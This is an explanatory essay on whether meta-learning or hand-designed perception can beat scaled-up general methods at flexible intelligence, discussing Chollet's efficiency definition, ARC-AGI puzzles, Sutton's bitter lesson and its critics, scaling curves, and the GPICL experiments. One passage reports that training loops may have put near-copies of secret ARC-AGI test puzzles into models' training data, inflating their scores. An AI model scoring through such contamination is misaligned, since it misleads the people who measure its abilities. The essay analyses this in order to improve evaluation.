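# Can meta-learning or hand-designed perception beat scaled-up general methods at flexible intelligence?

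## What flexible intelligence means and how it is tested

Flexible intelligence is the ability to master an unfamiliar task from little experience. For example, a woman who has never seen a certain kind of puzzle might study three solved ones, work out the rule they share, and solve a fourth without any practice.

Researchers disagree about how to build a machine that can do this. One approach relies on general methods, such as search and learning, which need little knowledge of the problem and improve with more computation. Developers scale these methods up by using larger models, more training data, and more computation during training or while the model works on its answer. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that such methods outperform those that build in human knowledge in the long run, and called this the bitter lesson. Researchers in two other programmes claim to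 have a better route. One is meta-learning, which trains a system across many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. The other gives a system hand-designed perception, organised around objects and explicit guesses about what its surroundings contain. Whether either can beat scaling depends a good deal on what "intelligence" and "beat" mean.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Much of the debate uses a definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded to run competitions on the idea, defines artificial general intelligence more briefly as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

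The formal version has a ratio at its core:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

(The full formula also weights each task by its value and each course of training by its likelihood.) Chollet measures these quantities as information, and takes the information in a solution to be the length of the shortest program that produces it. Priors are the part of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information it then acquires. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond the shortest program fitting the training examples. No general procedure can compute these lengths exactly, so the formula serves as a guide to designing tests, and nobody reports a value for it.

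The denominator matters most for the dispute over scaling. A programmer who writes the concept of an object into a vision system raises the system's priors, while a company that trains a model on most of the internet raises the model's experience, or its priors if measurement starts after training. Both increase the denominator, so both count against the system's score.

A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. As ARC Prize notes, developers can produce skill by supplying unlimited priors or training data. Case and Danger argue in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that, with unlimited resources, blindly trying every possibility would solve any task without intelligence. They use the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained from problems already solved,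 and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal efficiently with unfamiliar problems.

Training can also inflate a score in subtle ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, describes a loop in which developers ask a model to invent puzzles like those in a test, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the training data probably includes puzzles very similar to even a secret test puzzle, so the model hardly needs to adapt. The foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or by design, with its own earlier tests. Its evidence is a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colours that the puzzles conventionally assign to digits, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model was familiar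 with the format, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, could not say how many points that familiarity added.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This weaker claim is enough for comparing systems on unfamiliar tasks. A more practical problem is that the ratio leaves out computation, so two systems with the same priors and experience score the same even if one needs a thousand times more electricity.

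### Learning, and learning to learn

Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values called weights. Training a network means giving it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. The transformer, a network design from 2017, processes a sequence of items such as words, image patches or grid cells. In each layer, the network updates every position with information from other positions, computing from the content how much each of them should count.

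According to *ARC-AGI-3*, transformers made scaling attractive because developers could keep improving the performance of language models by adding data and computation, without changing the design. This was the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024. A second form of scaling grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Developers could then also improve performance by using more computation when the model answers.

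Every learner has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others before it sees data. For example, a learner given three points that lie roughly on a line could draw a straight line near them or a wild curve exactly through them, and the data doesn't rule out the curve. A system with no bias could not generalise, however many examples it saw. A plain transformer has a weak bias for images, so it has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. Hand-designed perception supplies such facts in advance. The two sides therefore differ in how much bias they put in and where they get it.

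A network can still adapt to a new task after training. In-context learning does this using examples or experience in the network's input, without changing its weights. For example, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an agent that runs on an open language model. In an unfamiliar game, the agent tries short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts worth reusing. It consults these files later, and no weights change in response to the games. Test-time training instead updates the weights on examples from the task being tested.

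Meta-learning makes this kind of adaptation the target of training. It has two loops. The inner loop learns one task: the system receives a few examples and has to answer a new case. The outer loop improves the learner across tasks: after each answer, training adjusts the system so that it will learn better from the examples of the next task. Write D for a task's examples, x for the new case, y for its right answer and θ for the weights. The outer loop then searches for the θ that minimises

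average over tasks of error( f_θ(D, x), y )

where f_θ is the network. If the inner loop is in-context learning, θ stays fixed within a task and only D changes. Other versions let the inner loop take a few training steps on the weights themselves.

But the quick inner loop depends on a slow outer loop that often takes a lot of compute. A system that masters a new task from five examples may have needed millions of tasks to get there, and it may fail on a task unlike any of them. Contrasting meta-learning with scaling is also awkward, since developers can scale the outer loop like any other training. Ordinary language-model training may even be an accidental outer loop, because text often contains a few instances of a pattern followed by another. It is still disputed whether designing the tasks deliberately produces more flexibility from the same resources.

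### Perception as a hypothesis

The roots of hand-designed perception go back further, to the nineteenth century, when the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing involves unconscious inference. The light that reaches the eye fits many possible scenes, and the brain settles on a likely one. The psychologist Richard Gregory later developed this idea into the view that perceptions are hypotheses, comparable to those of science. One of his demonstrations used a hollow mask. Seen from behind, the inside looks like an ordinary face bulging outward, because people have seen so many convex faces that the brain favors this interpretation even when the shading counts against it.

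Hypothesis-based perception applies this idea to machines. The system keeps explicit candidate explanations of its input and revises them as evidence arrives. If the candidates have probabilities, the system updates them using Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. A system that has touched a curved surface might hold "mug" and "bowl" as candidates, then move its sensor to check for a handle. A standard image classifier also scores each label, but it processes the picture it is given and has no step for gathering another observation to distinguish the two leading labels.

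Some systems combine this approach with scaling. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its input, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Schema has a language model guess which parts of a game screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what the game did, and revise. Such a program is a world model, a representation that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. People designed this procedure, but the guesses come from some of the largest models available. An experiment with Schema can therefore show that explicit hypotheses add something to a scaled-up model, but not that they make scaling unnecessary.

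### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Testing flexible intelligence requires tasks that nobody can prepare for, and the best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that Chollet began in 2019. Versions 1 and 2 use puzzles made of coloured grids. Chollet and colleagues describe each puzzle as having two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver gets a new input grid and has two attempts to construct its output.

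A small invented puzzle, with 0 for an empty cell, might look like this:

```
             input       output

Example 1    2 0 0       0 0 0
             0 0 0       0 0 0
             0 0 0       2 0 0

Example 2    0 0 3       0 0 0
             0 0 0       0 0 3
             0 0 5       0 0 5

Example 3    0 4 0       0 0 0
             0 4 0       0 4 0
             0 0 0       0 4 0

Test         6 0 0       ?
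             0 0 7
             1 0 0
```

Example 1 fits several rules, such as flipping the grid upside down or moving coloured cells down two rows. Example 2 rules out both, since a flip would have put the 5 on top, and the 3 moves only one row. It looks as if the 3 fell and landed on the 5. In Example 3 the 4 in the middle row also drops, and the other 4 comes down behind it, so the rule isn't limited to cells in the top row. Every coloured cell falls until it hits the bottom of the grid or another cell. In the test grid, the 6 lands on the 1 and the 7 drops to the bottom, so the rows from top to bottom are 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 1 0 7.

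Most people see this at once because they already have the idea that things fall and rest on each other. The benchmark permits such ideas. Its puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as notions of objects, simple geometry and counting, which children acquire very early. They require no language and no facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules down in advance, and two or three examples are far too few to train a network conventionally. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls ARC a meta-learning benchmark because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but the concepts behind them recur.

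People do well on these puzzles. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people from the general public had solved without training. Up to ten people attempted each puzzle, so those that were kept are not necessarily easy for everyone. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine more rules than the older ones and take longer to solve, about 300 seconds on average compared with 30, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

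ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player must work out what each action does and how to win by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with one particular harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels.

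### Four senses of "beat"

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry has reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so a claim that one approach beats another now needs more than a score to support it. Such a claim can mean four different things.

The plainest sense of "beat" is *a higher score at any cost*. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle. With a harness from the company Poetiq, which had the model repeatedly check and refine its answers, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle. The harness therefore beat the model alone by 23 points, at about 38 times the price.

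Those figures can't show whether it would still win if the plain model could also spend $31, so they don't establish a win *at equal compute*. Price is also only a rough measure of computation, and a comparison can count the computation used for answering, for training, or both. Frieder's agent for ARC-AGI-2 had four graphics processors and twelve hours, under competition rules that limit hardware and time. Such rules even out the computation used for answering, but they don't count what was used beforehand to train the 176-billion-parameter language model.

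Beating a rival *at equal data* means doing better after the same amount of experience. Vakde compares systems roughly this way, excluding large language models and anything that uses masses of synthetic puzzles, to find out how much a transformer can learn from about a thousand puzzles. This sense comes closest to Chollet's definition, but it controls only for experience, while the definition's denominator also includes built-in knowledge. A hand-designed system can win at equal data simply because its designers' knowledge makes up for the missing examples, so a comparison also has to consider what they built in. Data from before the task also differs from data gathered during it. The action count in ARC-AGI-3 measures how much a player has to try out in a new game, and it excludes the vast amount of text a model was trained on beforehand.

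The last sense is *faster improvement as compute grows*. Imagine that a hand-designed system scores 40% and gains 2 points with every doubling of computation, while a general method scores 20% and gains 5. The hand-designed system stays ahead for six doublings, but the general method overtakes it at the seventh, with 128 times the original computation. Sutton's argument is about this kind of improvement, so a hand-designed system that scores higher today with little computation does not refute it. Refuting it would require testing both systems with several amounts of computation and finding that the hand-designed system holds or widens its lead as computation grows.

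## The bitter lesson: the claim, its evidence and the objections

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, set out his argument in an essay of little more than a page. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and he was looking back over seventy years of AI research. He made four observations about that history:

1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
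2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even obstruct further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up search and learning with more computation.

His reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Most researchers work as if they will always have the same amount of it, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

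Sutton grants that human knowledge and growing computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice. Researchers have limited time and get attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation. Only the last of these is a technical obstacle. A large enough research group could work on both approaches at once, so his case for a conflict depends largely on whether built-in knowledge makes methods scale worse.

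### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force wasn't how people played. The same pattern appeared in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game. The programs that succeeded combined large-scale search with a value function, which estimates how good a position is and was learned through self-play.

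Sutton cites a speech recognition competition that DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical systems won, and deep learning later did even better with less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges, cylinders or hand-designed image features, but later replaced these with neural networks that learn their own features.

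These histories are not controlled comparisons, because the winners also had different hardware, data and designers. Chess has also become a less clear example. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, points out that the top program since 2020 has been Stockfish, which isn't a general method. But Stockfish isn't a clear counterexample either, because in 2020 its developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions.

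KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) raises a different difficulty, using game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, and examined hundreds of times fewer positions per move than the Stockfish of its day. Its search relied on an exact simulator of each game. Its successor, MuZero, instead learned to predict how each game works, and also set records on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. MuZero used four to five times fewer of Google's AI chips in training, partly because the chips had improved. The more general program therefore needed less computation. This fits Sutton's preference for removing human knowledge, but some of the gain came from people inventing better general methods, not just from running the old ones for longer.

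A more basic worry is that all four cases are well-defined tasks that researchers knew in advance. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson for AI* summarises a reply by the data scientist Katherine Bailey, who asked whether winning at chess had ever been the goal, or whether researchers chose chess because they believed mastering it required humanlike thinking. A chess program can play millions of games against itself before it meets an opponent. Its victory is evidence about the skill a program can reach regardless of the resources it uses, but only indirect evidence about how to master an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples.

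### What Sutton would build in

Sutton thinks the world and the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He therefore tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". He still wants them to build something in, but "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Meta-learning fits Sutton's prescription rather well, since the designers leave it to the outer loop to find a way of learning. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) trained sequence models to learn from a continuing stream of data, with the network's ordinary processing of its input replacing the hand-designed rule that normally updates the weights. The approach worked better with more data, and the paper calls it consistent with the bitter lesson. So if a meta-trained transformer beats an ordinary language model, Sutton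 could fairly count that as support for his view. But somebody has to supply the training tasks, and a designer who generates a million puzzles about moving objects has put a notion of objects into the system through those tasks.

Perception organised around objects and reference frames is much closer to what Sutton warns against, though part of the approach is general. Keeping several hypotheses and updating them with Bayes' rule works as well for diagnosing diseases as for recognising mugs. Sutton's objection applies to fixing in advance what the hypotheses can be about. Such a system could fail because its designers limited it to the wrong kinds of hypotheses, even if testing explicit hypotheses is a good idea.

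### Offset and exponent

Researchers often find that a model's error falls roughly as a power of the computation C that goes into it:

error = a · C^(−b)

Here the offset a is the error at one unit of compute, and the exponent b sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 21% if b = 0.1 and by about 37% if b = 0.2.

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a structured method has a = 1 and b = 0.1, and a general method has a = 4 and b = 0.2.

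| Compute | Error of structured method | Error of general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The curves cross where C^(−0.1) = 4 · C^(−0.2). Multiplying both sides by C^0.2 gives C^0.1 = 4, so C = 4^10, or about one million. The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the general method's exponent were 0.15, the curves would cross at 4^20, or about a trillion. In both cases, a team that stopped measuring at a thousand units would see the structured method well ahead.

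Now suppose that both exponents are 0.1. The general method then has four times the error at every level of compute, and needs about a million times as much compute to match the structured method. The dispute is therefore about whether structure changes only the offset or the exponent as well. Sutton's claim holds only if general methods have the larger exponent, and his opponents' claim holds only if structure leaves the exponent unchanged or raises it.

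His third observation, that progress from built-in knowledge levels off, suggests that the formula is missing something. If the knowledge is wrong or incomplete, the error may stop falling at a level that no amount of compute can reduce. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a simulation that increases data rather than compute. An expert's model that left out some of the relevant factors beat a flexible model while data were scarce, then fell behind as data grew. The flexible model used regularisation, a penalty on needless complexity, which cut the observations it needed for one level of performance from 1,500 to 175. An "oracle" model containing exactly the ten correct parameters was still considerably more efficient with data, so the problem with the expert's structure in this simulation was that it was incomplete.

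Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that most methods that stop helping at scale are "extra training data in disguise" (quoted in Yan, 2025, *Bias is the Absence of Data*). Built-in structure equivalent to a million extra examples would greatly help a system that has a hundred thousand, but would hardly help one that has a billion. The structured system's lead over a general one would therefore shrink as data grew, but the general system would never overtake it.

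It's hard to tell from past progress which of these possibilities is right. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), for example, models effective compute as a sum of a term for the year and a term for the logarithm of actual compute. Better algorithms then have the same effect as multiplying the compute budget, so the paper assumes that they change the offset and not the exponent. Researchers have tested this more directly by training image networks at several scales.

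### Where the human design goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He argued that people were still supplying the ingenuity, only in a different place. His first example, which Sutton had also used, is the image networks that replaced hand-designed features. These networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. People designed it that way so the network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

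Sutton's essay counts convolution among the successful methods, yet it lists symmetries among the things to leave out, and convolution builds in the symmetry that a cat is still a cat after moving to the left. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that Sutton describes a trend in which each generation of systems contains less human knowledge than the last. Some researchers expect this to continue. According to *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, the computer-vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann predicts that learned representations will replace even the explicit description of where a camera is and which way it points. Brooks's "many orders of magnitude" is a claim about the offset, and he could be right about that while Sutton is right about the long run.

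Brooks also discusses colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lighting. A network trained for self-driving cars read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Developers could collect and label images until a network learned the difference, but Brooks considers that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the ability directly.

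Li, in *Thoughts*, accepts that human design work moves from one layer to another, but draws a conclusion more favourable to Sutton. People used to design features, then they designed architectures and objectives, and at each stage automation took over the layer below. This argument has some merit, because a network design or a labelled dataset can serve thousands of applications, while a hand-written colour module does one job. Brooks is right that we have to count the human effort, but we should also count how many tasks it serves.

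The Oxford computer scientist Shimon Whiteson went further than Brooks, calling the history of AI a success story for human knowledge. He said researchers achieved this success with a conventional strategy, which Dynamically Typed quotes as "try many things and discard the 99% that fail". *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports that the reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári similarly considers it a fallacy that more data and less structure always wins, since nobody can predict what will work.

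Sutton has since made a similar point in *Richard Sutton*, an interview Patel published in September 2025. Asked why current networks generalise as well as they do, he credited researchers, who tried different representations until they found one that transferred well. He sees nothing in gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, that would make a network generalise well. This concedes a lot to Brooks about how today's systems came to work, though Sutton considers the reliance on researchers a defect and wants algorithms that would find such representations automatically.

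One reader, commenting under Brooks's essay, proposed a useful test: built-in knowledge should constrain incorrect solutions but not correct ones. Convolution nearly passes this test when applied to photographs. A rule that every object is a combination of cylinders fails it, and a system that relies on that rule will reach an error rate it can't get below.

Brooks's remaining objection concerns power use and the slowing improvement of chips. He put the computers in a self-driving car at about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. If so, the abundant computation Sutton expects might never arrive. But the computation developers use has not depended on single chips. OpenAI figures reproduced in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*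 (2019) show the compute behind leading results doubling every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Cheaper chips can't account for such a steep rise, so developers must also have been spending much more. That weakens Brooks's forecast, but it also means the supply of computation depends on budgets, which Sutton's essay doesn't discuss.

### When data are scarce

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected in April 2019 that data are limited, however much computation is available. Den Hengst, in a note that records Welling's reply, argues that Sutton credits only computation, although high-quality data may have mattered as much. The note adds that useful data for some tasks may be naturally limited.

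Chemistry shows how large the shortage of data can be. Wagen (2023), in *Bitter Lessons in Chemistry*, estimates that experimental datasets rarely exceed 100,000 data points and that even computed ones typically have ten million or fewer. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Laboratory robots will help, but Wagen doubts that they can close the gap. He proposes generating the data by calculating the properties of molecules from quantum mechanics, which chemists can do for enormous numbers of molecules as computation gets cheaper. Self-play also turned computation into training data for Go. This approach depends on a trustworthy simulator, which itself contains a great deal of human knowledge.

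In fields where data stay scarce, successful systems have contained a lot of built-in structure. Keivan (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein. Its designers built in the triangle inequality (the direct distance between two points can't exceed the distance by way of a third) and penalised predictions in which atoms collide. Keivan argues that such constraints were needed because there was little data per model parameter. Researchers who train networks to predict the forces between atoms are still debating whether to build in structure. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), one camp holds that symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world rather than rules of thumb. That is a good reason to expect that building them in won't limit a model's accuracy, but it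 doesn't show that a large network would fail to learn them.

Flexible intelligence is defined partly by having little data for each new task. An ARC-AGI puzzle comes with a fixed set of examples, so scaling can only add experience that the solver gains before it sees the puzzle. The limited-data objection therefore shows that the solver needs a strong inductive bias by that point, but it doesn't settle whether people should design that bias or a system should learn it from millions of other tasks.

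### The human knowledge inside language models

Language models are the most prominent products of scaling, so people often treat them as proof of the bitter lesson. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, disputes this and separates two readings of Sutton. On the "soft" reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need. The hard reading goes beyond anything Sutton wrote. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) calls it a popular belief that grew around the essay, and argues that it can't be right about data, because beyond some point new examples mostly resemble the old ones.

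Rogers mainly argues against applying even the soft reading to language models. Sutton wrote about knowledge that researchers put into a system's design, which leaves a loophole for knowledge in the training data. In chess or Go, a program can generate as much experience as it needs, all of uniform quality, using little besides computation. Text is different because somebody had to write it. Developers also choose their data with particular benchmarks in mind. The full text on ICLR Blogposts compares this to older AI practice, in which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, whereas developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), makes a similar comparison. AI companies spend billions of dollars on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and model answers. Millidge likens this to the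 expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders programmed specialists' reasoning directly.

An obvious reply is that models can now write their own training data. Rogers answers that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary, for example, but not the facts that belong in it. This answer is convincing for facts about the world and for how people use language, but much less so for mathematics, programming or grid puzzles, where a program can check an answer that no human wrote. The training loop that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, with invented puzzles and automatic checking, is closer to self-play than to learning from existing text. Tests of flexible intelligence mostly use tasks that a program can check, so Rogers's objection is weaker for them than for language in general.

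Sutton shares some of these doubts. In the 2025 interview, he told Patel that it was an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly exploit massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, in which case language models, like the hand-built chess programs, would have lost to methods that rely less on human knowledge.

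Sutton argued that such a model learns to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response to an action. He added that it has no goal, so nothing in a conversation marks its output as wrong, and an unexpected event doesn't change it. Patel countered that models detect mistakes and change their approach partway through a problem, and that text could give a system a good start before it learns from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice they got locked into that approach.

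Sutton's claim about unexpected events looks too strong for the systems of 2026. Frieder's game-playing agent, for instance, consults its own notes on which hypotheses a game has ruled out. Sutton could object that the agent's weights don't change, but that doesn't affect its score on a test of how quickly a system masters a new game.

OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* accepts Sutton's point that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but objects that discarding human data would require vastly more computation, since a system would have to rediscover what evolution and culture have already found. In the formula, human text lowers the offset, and Sutton is betting that learning from experience has the larger exponent. He supports the bet with history rather than measured curves. He told Patel that the bitter lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period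 in history", and it may not hold for the next seventy years.

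## Transformers trained to be learning algorithms: GPICL and TabPFN

Engineers normally choose the procedure a neural network uses to learn, such as gradient descent. If Sutton is right that researchers should build in only methods for discovering structure, perhaps a system could discover the learning procedure too. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested this in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* with an ordinary transformer they called the General-Purpose In-Context Learner, or GPICL. It receives a small set of labelled examples and has to classify a new case, but nothing in its design specifies how to learn from the examples.

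Earlier meta-learning systems contained more human design. MAML, from 2017, learns good starting weights but still uses gradient descent to learn each new task. VSML, which Louis Kirsch developed with Jürgen Schmidhuber, has built-in symmetries, so reordering the inputs or labels doesn't change how it learns. Such restrictions help a system find a method that generalises, but they take effort to design and may exclude better methods. Kirsch and colleagues therefore asked whether training on a wide enough range of tasks could lead a system to a general method without them.

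### How GPICL was trained

Meta-learning needs thousands of tasks, but there were far fewer suitable image datasets. Kirsch and colleagues therefore made tasks from existing datasets, mainly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every picture by the same random matrix, which turned each pixel into a random mixture of all the original pixels and made the pictures look like static. They also shuffled the ten labels at random, so every 3 might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in another.

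Within a task, the same matrix and the same shuffle apply to every picture, so two 3s are still numerically similar. A learner can therefore work out the classes from labelled examples, though knowing what a 3 normally looks like doesn't help.

The transformer processes a sequence of 100 pictures from one task. At each position it receives a picture together with the correct label of the previous picture, and it has to predict the current label. Its first prediction can only be a guess, but by the last one it has 99 labelled examples in its input. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

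J(θ) = E_{D∼p(D)} [ Σ_{j=1…N} ℓ( f_θ(D_{1:j−1}, x_j), y_j ) ]

Here p(D) is the distribution of tasks, D is a sequence of N labelled pictures from one task, and D_{1:j−1} is the part of D before picture x_j. The transformer f_θ predicts the label y_j from D_{1:j−1} and x_j. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the transformer gave to the right label. E is the average over tasks.

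This is the outer loop of meta-learning, with a sum that includes a prediction after each number of examples, so a transformer that learns quickly gets a lower loss than one that is accurate only at the end. Kirsch and colleagues used gradient descent for the outer loop, but after training, GPICL learns only in context.

### From memorizing to learning

A low training loss doesn't prove that the transformer has become a learning algorithm, because it could also have memorized the training tasks. To tell the difference, Kirsch and colleagues compared its first and last predictions in a sequence, on both familiar and new tasks. They found three kinds of behaviour as they increased the number of training tasks:

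- With few tasks, the transformer memorized them. It was accurate on familiar tasks from the start of the sequence and didn't improve with more examples.
- With more tasks, it used the early examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. Its accuracy improved during the sequence, but not on new tasks.
- With enough tasks, it also improved on new ones, including tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures that it had never trained on.

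General learning appeared only with at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model. The team looked more closely at a model of size 64, which represents each position in the sequence with 64 numbers (the default was 256). At around 6,000 tasks, some training runs ended in memorizing and others in general learning, with almost nothing in between. With more tasks, every run ended in general learning. But the threshold depends on the setup. In another experiment, 16,384 tasks were too few and 65,536 were enough.

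The GPICL paper also tested a simpler network that sees one picture at a time. The number of tasks this network could handle grew in proportion to its size, as expected if it stored each task separately, and it never generalised to new tasks. Once past the threshold, the transformer could handle an apparently unlimited number. This difference is good evidence that the transformer had switched to a different kind of solution.

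So generality depended on scale, but the scale was modest by today's standards, since most of the experiments could run on a single graphics processor. Within a fixed training budget, more tasks didn't always help. Training often stalled for a long time, in one case about 35,000 steps, before the loss suddenly dropped, and adding tasks lengthened the stall. Kirsch and colleagues could remove the stall by using the same label order for a fixed share of the tasks, which let the transformer memorize something easy first, but this meant that people had to adjust the mix of tasks by hand even in a deliberately minimal system.

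### Memory and unfamiliar datasets

A network that learns in context has to store what it has learned outside its weights. An LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, stores this in a vector of fixed length. A transformer keeps separate information for every position in every layer, so its memory grows with the number of examples. When Kirsch and colleagues varied the memory size of several designs, those with equally large memories learned about equally well, and memory size predicted how well they learned better than the number of weights did. This complicates the usual view of scaling, which measures a model's size by its number of weights.

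They then tested GPICL on datasets other than MNIST, which had supplied the training tasks for all the meta-learners. The table gives each method's accuracy on the hundredth picture, after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | What people built in | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The whole learning rule | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
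| MAML | Gradient descent, with learned starting weights | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| VSML | Symmetries | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| LSTM | Very little | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| GPICL | Very little | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |

GPICL beat gradient descent on all five datasets, which is impressive for a learning algorithm that nobody designed by hand. But VSML beat GPICL on all five, by between 1 and 6 points. Because of its symmetries, VSML was also hardly affected by the number of training tasks. The built-in structure had much the same effect as thousands of extra tasks, which fits Sutskever's description of such structure as training data in disguise. The experiment doesn't show whether GPICL would eventually catch up with VSML.

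GPICL is also less general than the label "general-purpose" suggests. It scores 19% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Much of what GPICL lacked was therefore knowledge about photographs, not all of which a better learning algorithm could get from 99 examples.

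### What later work added

GPICL is now four years old, and its training method matters more than its scores. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, 2023) applied the random projections to reinforcement learning experience, and the resulting agents could learn robotic control problems that were not in their training data. Other researchers have used meta-learning to teach networks to recombine the parts of simple languages and to train agents that adapt to new simulated worlds.

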